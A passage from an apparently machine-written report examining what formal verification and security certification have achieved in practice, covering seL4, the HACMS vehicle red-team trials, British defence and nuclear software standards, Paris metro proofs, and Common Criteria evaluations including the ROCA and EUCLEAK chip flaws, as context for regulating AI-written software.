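The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. The new access right touched less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. By 2017 the proofs had grown from about 200,000 lines to more than 600,000, partly because the team had proved more properties. In return, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. This trade works for a kernel that changes slowly, but it would work much less well for software that an AI system rewrites every week, unless the proofs could be repaired just as quickly.

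### Attacks on verified vehicles

In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called HACMS to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written partly by people at DARPA, describes how a red team of professional attackers first spent six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

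Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that rules out the memory errors behind many attacks. They also proved that the aircraft would drop any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The red team had another six weeks and access to every document, but failed to break in over the air.

In the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and split the computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for Linux with an unverified camera program. They gave the red team full control of the Linux compartment, as if a hack had already succeeded. During a flight, the red team destroyed the camera program but couldn't disturb the flight controls. It also failed to escape from the Linux compartment on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that the researchers had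 modified similarly.

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more mixed. It credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but lists weaknesses that remained at the end. One aircraft could still leave the area its software was meant to keep it in, and the attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Draper Laboratory attributes both to specifications that didn't match what people wanted, like the valve limit of 80 on a pipe that can take only 60. Radio links also remained vulnerable, because the programme had decided early on to leave out much of communications security. Some users had misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed.

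These results support verifying a small core and using it to contain everything else. They are weaker evidence that a whole vehicle is secure, because six weeks without a break-in can't show that none is possible. *Formally verified software in the real world*, by the seL4 team, describes such a system as highly robust "even without formal proof of its overall security".

An outside test of another verified program gave similar results. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, found by feeding them random programs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, had bugs too, but Fisher and colleagues note that these were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found none of the bugs in CompCert's verified core that they had found in every other compiler.

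### Can anyone quote a price?

None of these projects shows what formal assurance costs on average, because specialists ran all of them and chose what to verify, usually a small core. LOCK's mathematicians generally had graduate degrees, and Smith writes that experienced leaders for such teams were very rare. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. If a law suddenly required proof from thousands of companies, they would have to rely on much less experienced people, or on tools that did the work instead.

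Multiplying $362 by the length of a larger program wouldn't reliably predict its cost, either. Klein and colleagues found that the length of a proof within seL4 grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement to be proved, and that effort grew in line with the length of the proof. If that holds for whole systems, a specification twice as long takes four times the work. Splitting the system into k independent parts would help, since each part would need 1/k² of the effort and all k together 1/k, plus the effort of proving that the parts fit together. CompCert, which works in more than ten separate passes, took about 3 person-years in total, but in seL4 almost everything depends on everything else. The square rule is uncertain, because it fitted only about 50 of some 200 collections of proofs in a public archive, though software proofs were well represented among the 50. Klein and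 colleagues say that nobody has a reliable way to predict the cost of a proof.

The effort of proof also depends on how much the specification requires. For the same valve code, proving that the result lies between 0 and 80 takes less work than proving that it is also the closest permitted value to the request. For this reason, Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) objects to papers that rank projects by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser has an interest in the comparison, since his own project, seL4, has the worst ratio of the six systems he lists, but it also has the longest specification. He adds that six systems are too few to support firm conclusions.

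Fisher and colleagues advise verifying only the code on which the security of the whole system depends, and writing that code and its proof together. Proving existing code costs more, because someone has to work out afterwards what it was meant to do. A regulator who asked for proof only after an AI system had delivered the finished program would make the proof more expensive.

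## Has anyone required proof for critical software, and did the requirement last?

The UK Ministry of Defence came closest to imposing a general mandate. In 1991 it told its suppliers to use formal methods for all safety-critical software, but it dropped the rule in 2005. The Orange Book's A1 class required proof only from vendors who chose to seek that rating. Nuclear regulators in Canada and Britain demanded mathematical checks for individual reactors, and the Paris transport operator RATP bought a driverless metro line with proved software. Proof remained in use longest in rail and at a Canadian nuclear utility, although no general law required it in either case.

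### A mandate for British defence software

In April 1989, a UK defence minister told MPs that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be compulsory (Hansard, the UK parliamentary record, 1989). Later that month he said the ministry had to write its own standard because no adequate one existed (Hansard, 1989). The draft of Defence Standard 00-55 came out in May and called for a formal specification, a formal design, and formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code.

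Several defence companies tried to persuade the UK Ministry of Defence to withdraw its draft of Defence Standard 00–55 (Jones and Thomas, 2020, *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*). Suppliers said that existing technology could not support so much formality (King, Hammond and colleagues, *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*). The ministry issued the standard anyway in April 1991, labelled "interim". It applied only to software that the ministry or its suppliers had designated safety-critical, but Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, still described it as a mandate across a large and influential part of British industry.

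### SHOLIS, the test case

The ministry required SHOLIS, a shipboard computer that tells the crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, to meet the interim standard. SHOLIS compares sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. A fault could destroy an aircraft. Praxis, a software company that specialised in formal methods, began work on it in 1993. According to Chapman, a Praxis engineer, SHOLIS was the first system whose developers tried to meet every requirement in the standard.

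The team first wrote a 300-page specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and proved about 150 properties of the specification and design. Most of these proofs showed that an operation had a possible result in every situation where it might run. Suppose an operation raises a setting by one. If the setting is already at its maximum, no permitted result exists, so the proof fails and the engineer has to add the missing case. The team also proved that the alarm sounds when readings are outside the limits and stays silent when they are inside. Engineers wrote most of the proofs by hand, without a proof checker to confirm them.

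The programmers then wrote the code in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language without features that are hard to reason about, such as pointers. They added annotations stating what each critical routine must achieve. A tool turned the code and annotations into logical statements called verification conditions. If all of a routine's conditions are true and the routine finishes, it does what its annotations require.

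The clamp function from the water plant must return a result between 0 and 80. The tool would produce one condition for each path through the code. On the path that returns x unchanged, the condition is "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 80, then 0 ≤ x ≤ 80", which is true. If the programmer had typed 100 instead of 80 in the test, the condition would be "if 0 ≤ x ≤ 100, then 0 ≤ x ≤ 80". That is false, so the proof would fail and point to the faulty line.

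SHOLIS had 27,000 lines of Ada, not counting comments and annotations, and produced about 9,000 verification conditions. Of these, 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as division by zero. A program automatically proved 6,800 of the 9,000, and engineers used an interactive tool to deal with nearly all the rest.

The team recorded where it found each of about 330 faults and how much effort each phase took. King's earlier conference paper on the project, *The Value of Verification* (1999), gives the percentages. The last column of the table is the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

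| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification and design | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

By this measure, the Z proofs were about ten times as efficient as unit testing. But they had the advantage of coming first, when the easy faults were still there to find, and they depended on a specification. Including the work of writing that specification, and the faults found while writing it, lowers the ratio to 2.6, which is still a little better than the best kind of testing.

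Another comparison from the project is harder to dismiss. While two engineers worked on the Z proofs, a separate team at Praxis studied the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. The two groups spent similar effort, but the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. King and colleagues think that proof forced the engineers to understand the specification more deeply. In six cases the proof would have succeeded, but the person writing it noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour. That benefit might disappear if an AI system produced the proof without a person reading along.

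The code proofs' recorded results are less impressive, partly because testers had already removed many faults. Testing also caught errors in two critical calculations where SPARK's model of arithmetic could not handle rounding. But the code proofs found a path through the program that broke one of its safety rules, and a developer then reproduced the fault by pressing a few buttons on the test machine.

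All the proof work took about 7% of the project's 19 person-years, or roughly 16 person-months. This is far less than LOCK or seL4 needed, but the Z proofs were mostly hand arguments, and the team proved full behaviour only for the most critical code. King and colleagues had not compared how serious the faults were, and they accept that one project can't settle the question. Three of the four worked for Praxis, which sold this kind of development. The four also give some credit to the simple design, with one program running on one processor, and doubt they could have proved as much about a distributed system.

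The ministry had required proofs, an unusual kind of evidence, but nobody from the customer's side inspected them. Engineers at Praxis, the contractor, reviewed each other's work, and the company's separate checking team looked at a sample.

### From required methods to safety arguments

SHOLIS undermined the objection that suppliers could not comply. In August 1997, the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* replaced the interim version. Jones and Thomas report that it kept the requirement for formal methods and included examples from SHOLIS.

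The larger change came in the next decade, when the ministry rewrote a companion standard, 00-56, which had dealt with hazard analysis. Hamilton (2005) describes the new approach as goal-based. The ministry no longer prescribed how to develop the software, but suppliers had to justify their systems with a safety case. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. For the water plant, a supplier might argue that the pipe can't burst because the clamp function limits the opening, tests show that the valve stays within that limit, and a mechanical relief valve opens if the clamp function and the valve both fail. A proof about the clamp function would be good evidence, but the supplier could offer test results instead.

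Hamilton gives flexibility as the main advantage of safety cases, especially for systems that use commercial off-the-shelf components. A supplier that buys an operating system usually can't prove much about it, so a strict proof requirement would have forced the ministry to grant exceptions or give up the product. Safety cases also fit Fetzer's argument that a proof about a program doesn't cover the machine or its surroundings.

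The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 and expected 00-56 to give suppliers enough guidance on software. Jolliffe (2014) writes in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that this guidance "proved elusive", and people kept downloading the obsolete standard more often than almost any other defence standard. The ministry decided to bring it back, and a new draft appeared in July 2014. According to Jones and Thomas, the third issue of 00-55 recommends civil standards, including the DO-178 guidance used in aviation. The reissued standard did not restore the original mandate. The ministry has since kept the goal-based approach in the sixth issue of 00-56.

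Civil industry never made formal methods mandatory. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of programmable electronic systems, recommends them for the most critical software, where a dangerous failure may occur at most once in 100 million hours of continuous operation. Jones and Thomas write that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory. As a co-founder of Praxis, Thomas had a commercial interest in such a rule, but the standard's wording is consistent with his account.

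### What "proved" meant for VIPER

The same ministry was involved in a dispute over what a proof had shown. In the 1980s its research establishment at Malvern designed VIPER, a simple microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and promoted it as mathematically proved correct. The designers described the chip at several levels of detail, from a short specification of what each instruction does down to the circuit. A complete proof would have had to connect each level to the next.

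Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used a theorem prover to connect the top specification to the level below it, and published the result in 1988 as a proof of "the first level". Cohn then completed only part of the next step. The designers relied on hand arguments and systematic simulation for the lower levels. Cohn also warned that even a complete proof would only relate one description to another, and could not establish anything about a manufactured chip.

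Charter Technologies, a small company licensed to sell VIPER products, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that officials had misrepresented the proof. The ministry contested the claim. Charter went into liquidation before a trial, so no judge decided whether "proved" requires formal proof at every level of the design or whether careful engineering arguments are enough. Reviewers commissioned by NASA had already concluded that VIPER had not been completely formally verified.

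VIPER's designers and critics could agree on exactly what work had been done and still disagree about whether the chip was "proved", so the dispute didn't depend on anyone finding a fault. A rule requiring only that AI-written code be "formally verified" would invite the same argument. To avoid this, the rule would have to specify the property to be proved, the two descriptions that the proof connects, and everything between the proof and the running machine that was only tested or assumed.

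### Two nuclear regulators and finished software

Ontario Hydro, a Canadian electricity company, decided in 1982 to let computers make all the decisions in the two emergency shutdown systems of its Darlington nuclear station. No Canadian reactor had used computers this way before. The two systems were separate and deliberately different, so that one mistake would be less likely to disable both. Their software comprised 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired engineer from the utility's successor company.

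By 1987 the Atomic Energy Control Board, the regulator, had serious doubts about the software and its documentation, although the programs already existed. It adopted a method of inspection based on the ideas of the computer scientist David Parnas. The method describes both the requirements and the code in tables, which engineers can read more easily than long formulas. A simplified requirement for a pressure alarm could look like this:

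| Pressure p | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| p ≤ 90 | Off |
| 90 < p < 100 | Same as before |
| p ≥ 100 | On |

The middle row stops the signal from flickering when the pressure hovers around one value. Inspectors first check that the rows cover every possible pressure and never overlap. Other people use the code to write a second table showing what the program does. If the programmer typed `p > 100` instead of `p >= 100`, the second table's last row reads `p > 100` and its middle row includes 100. A third group compares the tables and finds that at exactly 100 the program would leave the signal off if it was off before, rather than turn it on. At Darlington, people did this work largely by hand.

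The regulator approved the first licence in 1990, about three years after it raised its concerns. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum report that it then gave Ontario Hydro several years to redesign the software to make it easier to maintain. A program can meet its requirements and still be so awkwardly built that each later change requires another long inspection.

Opponents of tabular methods often cite the difficulty and cost of the first Darlington inspection. In *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, Lawford and Wassyng reply that any formal method would have been difficult to apply to software not written with verification in mind. Both worked on the later methods and so had reason to defend them, but evidence from a British reactor independently supports their argument.

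The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate decided that the software for Sizewell B's main protection system, the first programmable one in a British reactor, needed formal verification. The American company Westinghouse had already written about 100,000 lines without a formal specification. Starting in 1989, a British team translated the English requirements into mathematics by hand and converted the code into a form that the analysis tool MALPAS could read. Jones and Thomas report that the work took until 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line. In a review, the reactor's owner, Nuclear Electric, attributed the cost largely to the manual translation and recommended planning for such checks during design.

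Analysts at Sizewell B also had to derive specifications for individual components from the code. This is risky because a specification derived from faulty code may reproduce the fault.

Ontario Hydro built its replacement software for Darlington differently. In the 1990s its engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start, and used a theorem prover called PVS to help check one against the other. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* explains that they based these checks on four kinds of quantity. There is the real pressure m, the number the sensor sends to the computer, the number the computer sends out, and the resulting state of the shutdown equipment. In the simplest case, the software is correct if

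OUT(SOFT(IN(m))) = REQ(m)

for every physically possible m. IN describes the sensor, SOFT the program and OUT the equipment, while REQ gives the state that the equipment should be in. If the sensor always reads 2 units low, for instance, a program that triggers at a reading of 100 shuts the reactor down only at a real pressure of 102. The program alone looks correct, but the equation fails. Real sensors are not perfectly accurate, so the engineers had to allow for tolerances, but the method includes the machinery that VIPER's proof, and most proofs of programs, leave out.

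The utility went on using tables for safety-critical software. Its staff had extended Parnas's method and, in Kelly's words, "made [it] to work". The regulator also kept looking for evidence about formal methods. It helped pay for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which studied 12 projects, partly to inform future regulation. But after Darlington, the regulator did not demand proof alone. Kurt Asmis, who worked on the licensing, writes that regulators put heavy emphasis on testing, inspection, standard processes and qualified people.

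### Driverless trains in Paris

RATP's first use of proof was closer to Darlington's. Engineers verified much of the critical code in SACEM, which controls train speeds on the RER A line, after it was written but before the system went into service in 1989. For Line 14, a driverless metro line that opened in October 1998, the supplier Matra Transport used proof from the beginning.

Matra wrote the safety-critical software in B, a method developed by Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had earlier helped to create Z. A developer using B starts with a small abstract model that has a state, some operations and an invariant, which is a property that must always be true. Suppose the invariant is that no section of track holds more than one train, and one operation moves a train into the next section. The developer must prove that if the invariant holds before the move, it also holds afterwards. The proof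 fails unless the operation first checks that the next section is empty.

The developer then adds detail in small steps, proving at each step that the new version behaves as the previous one allows. The last version is close enough to ordinary code that a program can translate it into Ada.

Abrial reports about 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of generated Ada and 27,800 proofs for Line 14. The tools completed about 92% of the proofs automatically, and he estimates the rest took about seven person-months. That estimate excludes the work of writing the models, which was probably much larger. Matra's engineers skipped unit tests for this software and relied on tests of the whole system.

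No faults were found in the proved software during those tests or in its first years of service. In 2007 engineers at ClearSy, a French company that sells tools for B, wrote that the software was still at version 1.0 with no known bug. ClearSy has an interest in reporting B's success, and nobody built the same system without B for comparison. The proofs also covered only the safety-critical part of the line's software, and could not show that its requirements were right. Still, nearly a decade of daily service without a correction is much stronger evidence than a short trial.

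RATP and its suppliers kept using B. The automatic shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, which opened in 2007, has nearly twice as much generated code as Line 14. But Abrial estimates that it needed only about five person-months of manual proof, because the tools proved a larger share automatically. Siemens, which took over Matra's rail business, also used B for train control in New York. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, "highly recommends" formal methods at its top safety levels but does not require them. Suppliers seem to have stayed with B because they could reuse models, tools and trained staff from one line to the next, and because RATP had engineers who understood the proofs it was buying.

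### What separated the lasting requirements from the rest

The timing of the proof seems to have mattered most. Regulators at Darlington and Sizewell B asked for it after the programmers had finished, and people in both countries complained about the cost for much the same reason. Darlington's engineers later rebuilt the same kind of system with the checks planned in, and they kept the method. Line 14's engineers planned the checks in from the start. But 00-55 also required formal work during development, so timing can't explain why the ministry dropped it.

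The scope of the rules probably explains why the proof requirement lasted for shutdown systems and train controls but not under the UK's Defence Standard 00-55. Shutdown systems and train controls perform a few safety functions that engineers can state precisely and that change slowly. 00-55 covered any defence software designated safety-critical, regardless of its function or how much of it came from other companies. One shipboard instrument showed that compliance was possible, but not that the same rule suited every weapon, aircraft and commercial component the Ministry of Defence bought.

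Expertise on the buyer's side seems to have helped as well. The Canadian regulator took an active part in the Darlington inspection, and RATP could judge its suppliers' work, but the Ministry of Defence did not examine the SHOLIS proofs. Voluntary use can also fade for lack of people. IBM and Oxford University won a Queen's Award in 1992 for applying Z to CICS, IBM's widely used transaction software. When some of those involved met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Jones and Steve King, who both worked on the project, attribute this to a shortage of committed staff, some of whom moved on, and to less sympathetic managers. O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, still describe formal methods in the nuclear industry as usually requiring rare and often expensive skills.

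Companies that can produce proofs may also have a reason not to show them to a regulator. Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, which runs British air traffic control, before NATS ordered a new system that Praxis's successor would build with Z and SPARK. Someone objected that if NATS gave the Civil Aviation Authority formal proofs as safety evidence, the regulator might demand equally strong evidence every time. NATS ordered the system anyway.

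## Did Common Criteria certificates make products more secure?

Common Criteria evaluations led vendors to fix some flaws, but nobody has measured how much more secure certified products are than uncertified ones. The largest statistical study found no significant link between a product's assurance level and its number of known vulnerabilities, though products at higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe ones. That comparison left out smart cards, which go through the toughest evaluations. Even so, evaluators of smart-card chips missed two serious flaws for years.

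### How a certificate is made

The Orange Book's classes tied security features to evidence, so a vendor that wanted B2's scrutiny also had to build B2's mandatory controls. Common Criteria lets vendors choose the features and the evidence separately. A vendor first writes a security target, which describes the product, the environment it is meant for, the threats it should withstand and the security functions it claims to have. The security target also defines the target of evaluation and states which EAL the vendor wants. For common kinds of product, such as firewalls and smart cards, vendors can start from a template called a protection profile. A government agency can write one to specify what it wants to buy, or several vendors can write one together.

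The maker of the water-plant controller, for instance, might claim that only a logged-in operator can change the valve's upper limit. The laboratory would then examine the login and the settings, but it would have no reason to check the clamp function, because the maker hasn't claimed anything about it.

The EAL determines how rigorously the laboratory examines the product. The table follows the summary in *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

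| Level | Focus | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functions | Independent tests against a specification, for uses where the threats aren't serious |
| EAL2 | Structure | A low to moderate level of independent assurance |
| EAL3 | Method | A check of some of the vendor's test results, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL4 | Method and design | An independent search for obvious vulnerabilities |
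| EAL5 | Semiformal design | A search that must show resistance to attackers of moderate ability |
| EAL6 | Semiformal, verified design | An independent search that must show resistance to highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formal design | Independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results, for extremely risky uses |

A semiformal design uses a notation with fixed rules instead of ordinary prose. Even the highest levels have the same limit as A1. They require formal verification of the specification but not of the code, as *sec-certs*, a 2023 study from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, points out.

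The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), in 1997. When GAO reviewed it, a vendor could choose any of ten accredited commercial laboratories and negotiate the price, which gave the laboratory a reason to keep its customer happy. The laboratory studied the vendor's documents, tested the product and wrote a confidential report. NIAP staff called validators reviewed this work, published a shorter report and issued the certificate. For evaluations above EAL4, the NSA did the extra testing itself. By early 2006, 22 countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. The EU has since built its own scheme on Common Criteria.

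The certificate confirms only that the product meets the claims in its security target. The federal committee that sets policy for national security systems warned buyers that a product is not necessarily secure just because it is on the list of validated products.

### Assuming the attacker away

Norway's scheme certified a network camera on the assumption that its local network was always trustworthy. The certification report stated that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to that network. Janovsky and colleagues conclude that the laboratory probably didn't test the camera's network interface. The certificate would therefore give a buyer almost no evidence that the camera could withstand an attack from one of hundreds of laptops on an office network.

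The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro made a similar objection to an EAL4 certificate for Windows. The certificate assumed that the computer's users were well managed and not hostile. Two of the vendors that GAO visited had used a protection profile meant to protect against accidental or casual attempts to get past a system's security, but not against a determined attacker, whatever the EAL.

Narrowing the target is sometimes legitimate. GAO notes that evaluators may be able to examine less of a product if a few small modules perform all its security functions. Verifying a small core such as seL4 relies on the same idea. In the camera's case, though, the evaluators left out the most likely route of attack.

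Janovsky and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors avoid scrutiny by having less of the product evaluated instead of improving it, but nobody knows how common this is. Buyers can find it hard to tell whether a vendor has done this, because the description of what was evaluated is informal and spread across several documents. Some vendors now supply a program that checks whether a product is running in its certified configuration.

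### What evaluation cost in the 2000s

*NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004) reports estimates of evaluation costs and times that Jean Schaffer, NIAP's director, gave in October 2004, based on reports from the laboratories. An EAL2 evaluation, typical for a firewall or router, cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. EAL4 evaluations, which included those of operating systems, cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years.

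GAO also used figures from laboratories, but its charts for EAL2 to EAL4 stop at 25 months and $350,000, which is less than half of Schaffer's highest cost. GAO charted only a sample of evaluations, so a few very expensive ones outside it could explain the difference.

Vendors usually waited longer than these times suggest. Laboratories counted from the day they signed a contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from the decision to seek a certificate until they received it. Laboratory officials said vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents. An evaluation that a laboratory counted as six months could therefore take the vendor a year. Vendors that had kept their documents up to date got through later evaluations faster and more cheaply.

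Despite the cost, vendors took part once the government insisted. From July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, with case-by-case exceptions. The US list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation. This growth resembled the rush for C2 ratings in the 1990s. NIAP had trouble keeping up because it lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005 and needed one to two years to train each replacement.

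### Flaws fixed and features dropped

Schaffer also said that evaluation had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of the products and added or extended security features in about 40%. NIAP officials later told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found mistakes in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software.

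These reports make it likely that evaluation did some good, but they all come from people with a stake in the scheme. GAO found that NIAP had never collected and analysed data on the flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories and vendors had signed nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders therefore could not check Schaffer's percentages or tell whether the fixes addressed serious flaws. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed.

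Every product that had completed evaluation by October 2004 had passed. This is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because a vendor could either fix a flawed feature or remove it from the evaluation. If the laboratory found a flaw in the water controller's remote login, the vendor could take remote login out of the target of evaluation, receive the certificate and still sell the controller with remote login.

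Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, most often help in choosing what to buy. But 10 of the 18 complained that the list of evaluated products didn't have the latest versions, and 7 couldn't find products they needed.

The US scheme later stopped evaluating products against EALs and now accepts them only if they follow an approved protection profile, which lists the functions that one type of product must have and the tests for each. A vendor can no longer leave out an awkward function that the profile requires, and different laboratories are more likely to reach the same verdict. But the laboratory does much less open-ended analysis of the design than at EAL4, so it is more likely to miss a weakness that the profile's authors didn't think of.

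### Comparing certificates with known vulnerabilities

The Masaryk team tried to measure whether certification made products more secure, which the schemes themselves had not done. It gathered the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to extract information from more than 10,000 accompanying documents. It then matched the certified products with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of publicly known flaws and the product versions they affect.

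Matching was difficult because the certificates and the database name products differently. The software accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the main parts of the version number agreed and the product names were similar enough, so it could match a certified version 5.1.2 with a record for version 5.1. To test the method, two researchers independently checked the results for 100 randomly chosen certificates with at least one match. They judged 89% of the matches correct, and 81% of the certificates had no wrong matches. The team had tuned the software to avoid false matches, so it probably missed some real ones.

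It linked 362 certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, though a vendor may have patched its product without changing the version number that the software compared. The most common weaknesses, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer, were much the same as in open-source software.

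The researchers then tested whether products at higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which would be −1 if a higher level always went with fewer vulnerabilities and 0 if there were no consistent tendency either way. They tested both the EAL and some of the individual requirements that make it up.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
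|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Configuration management means tracking every version of the product's parts and documents. The correlations with severity are weaker than Janovsky and colleagues suggest by calling them strong. A correlation of −0.28 means that differences in EAL account for only about 8% of the variation in how products rank by severity. That correlation is also based on far fewer products, because a product without known vulnerabilities has no average severity.

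A correlation can't show whether evaluation made products more secure. Vendors that seek higher levels may be more careful anyway, which would make evaluation look more useful than it is. Evaluation could also look less useful than it is. In Schaffer's examples, operating systems were evaluated at EAL4 and routers at EAL2. Operating systems are large and attract many people looking for flaws, so they might have more known vulnerabilities even if evaluation helped. The study also compared certified products only with one another, and it counted flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation.

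The analysis excluded smart cards, which is its biggest gap. Their makers rarely report flaws through the public database, where the team found only two distinct vulnerabilities affecting 23 smart-card certificates. But *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smart cards account for 32% of all Common Criteria certificates and 72% of the active ones at EAL4 or above. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about most of the products that laboratories examine hardest.

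### Two flaws in certified chips

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its certified security chips. To create a pair of RSA keys, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product. The keys are safe only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. Infineon's library picked primes that followed a pattern, which greatly shortened the search for them. As a result, for some common key lengths, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without physical access to the chip.

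The other flaw, EUCLEAK, was also in Infineon's library but in a different kind of signature, called ECDSA. To sign a message, the chip picks a random number k that it will use only once, derives a number r from it, and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, and N is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Everything except k and d is public, so anyone who learns k can solve the equation for d. Infineon's chips calculated k⁻¹, the inverse of k, by a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions, worked out k from the timing, and recovered the private key of a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in to online accounts.

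EUCLEAK was much harder to exploit than ROCA. The attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device, and often the owner's password as well. Roche estimated that the basic equipment costs about €10,000. Developing the attack took two years. He therefore advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, which still protect them better against fake login pages than having no such device.

Even so, the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for about 14 years and had gone undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The chips used as trusted platform modules (TPMs), which protect a computer's cryptographic keys and start-up process, went through the second-highest level of vulnerability analysis, and the others went through the highest.

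Some of those 80 evaluations probably relied on earlier work instead of searching afresh for flaws. Products in the same family often share components, and laboratories can reuse parts of an earlier evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues write that the same laboratory usually does a product's re-evaluations. Roche believes that nobody had previously shown an attack on this method of calculating inverses, so evaluators who concentrated on known attacks may have overlooked it. The laboratories' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the evaluators looked.

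Formal verification would have caught these flaws only if the specification had required unpredictable primes and a running time that doesn't depend on secret numbers. Infineon's weak primes were real primes of the right length, and the calculation of k⁻¹ gave the correct result.

### What certification did for smart cards

Smart-card evaluations at least address the threat that matters, because they assume that the attacker has the card and can measure or tamper with the chip. The camera's evaluation, by contrast, assumed that attackers couldn't reach its network. The smart-card assumption gave specialised laboratories a reason to try physical attacks on chips before criminals did, and made it normal for vendors to pay for such tests.

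Certification also gave the industry an orderly way to build on tested parts. A laboratory usually evaluates the chip first and then the software that runs on it, relying on the chip's certificate. Janovsky and colleagues found that about 62% of smart-card certificates refer to another certified product that they use in this way. The German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months to keep the evidence current. This reuse also concentrates risk, because about a dozen components each support at least a tenth of all certified products, and a flaw in one can affect many products.

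A smart card can also be insecure because its developers misused an otherwise secure component. In 2019 researchers published Minerva, a timing attack that worked on a certified smart card. The card's cryptographic library was also certified, and its security target described both protected functions and faster ones without the same protection against attacks based on measurement. The researchers think the card's developers probably chose the fast functions by mistake.

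They could work this out because the certification documents were public. These documents also help people find other products with the same flaw. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to those 16. When Roche's company attacked Google's Titan security key in 2021, it used certification reports to find similar cards. That search took up to a day, and the Masaryk software later did it in 15 minutes.

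But even with good records, the warning didn't reach everyone in time. In June 2017 an Austrian health-care provider sent EU members a memo about the ROCA vulnerability that named two affected products and a company that built products on the chips, but not Infineon, which made the chips. Estonia's government learned only in early September that its national identity cards were affected, shortly before local elections in which people would use them to vote online. The cards used a different chip with the same vulnerable library, so even someone who followed every reference from the products in the memo would have missed them.

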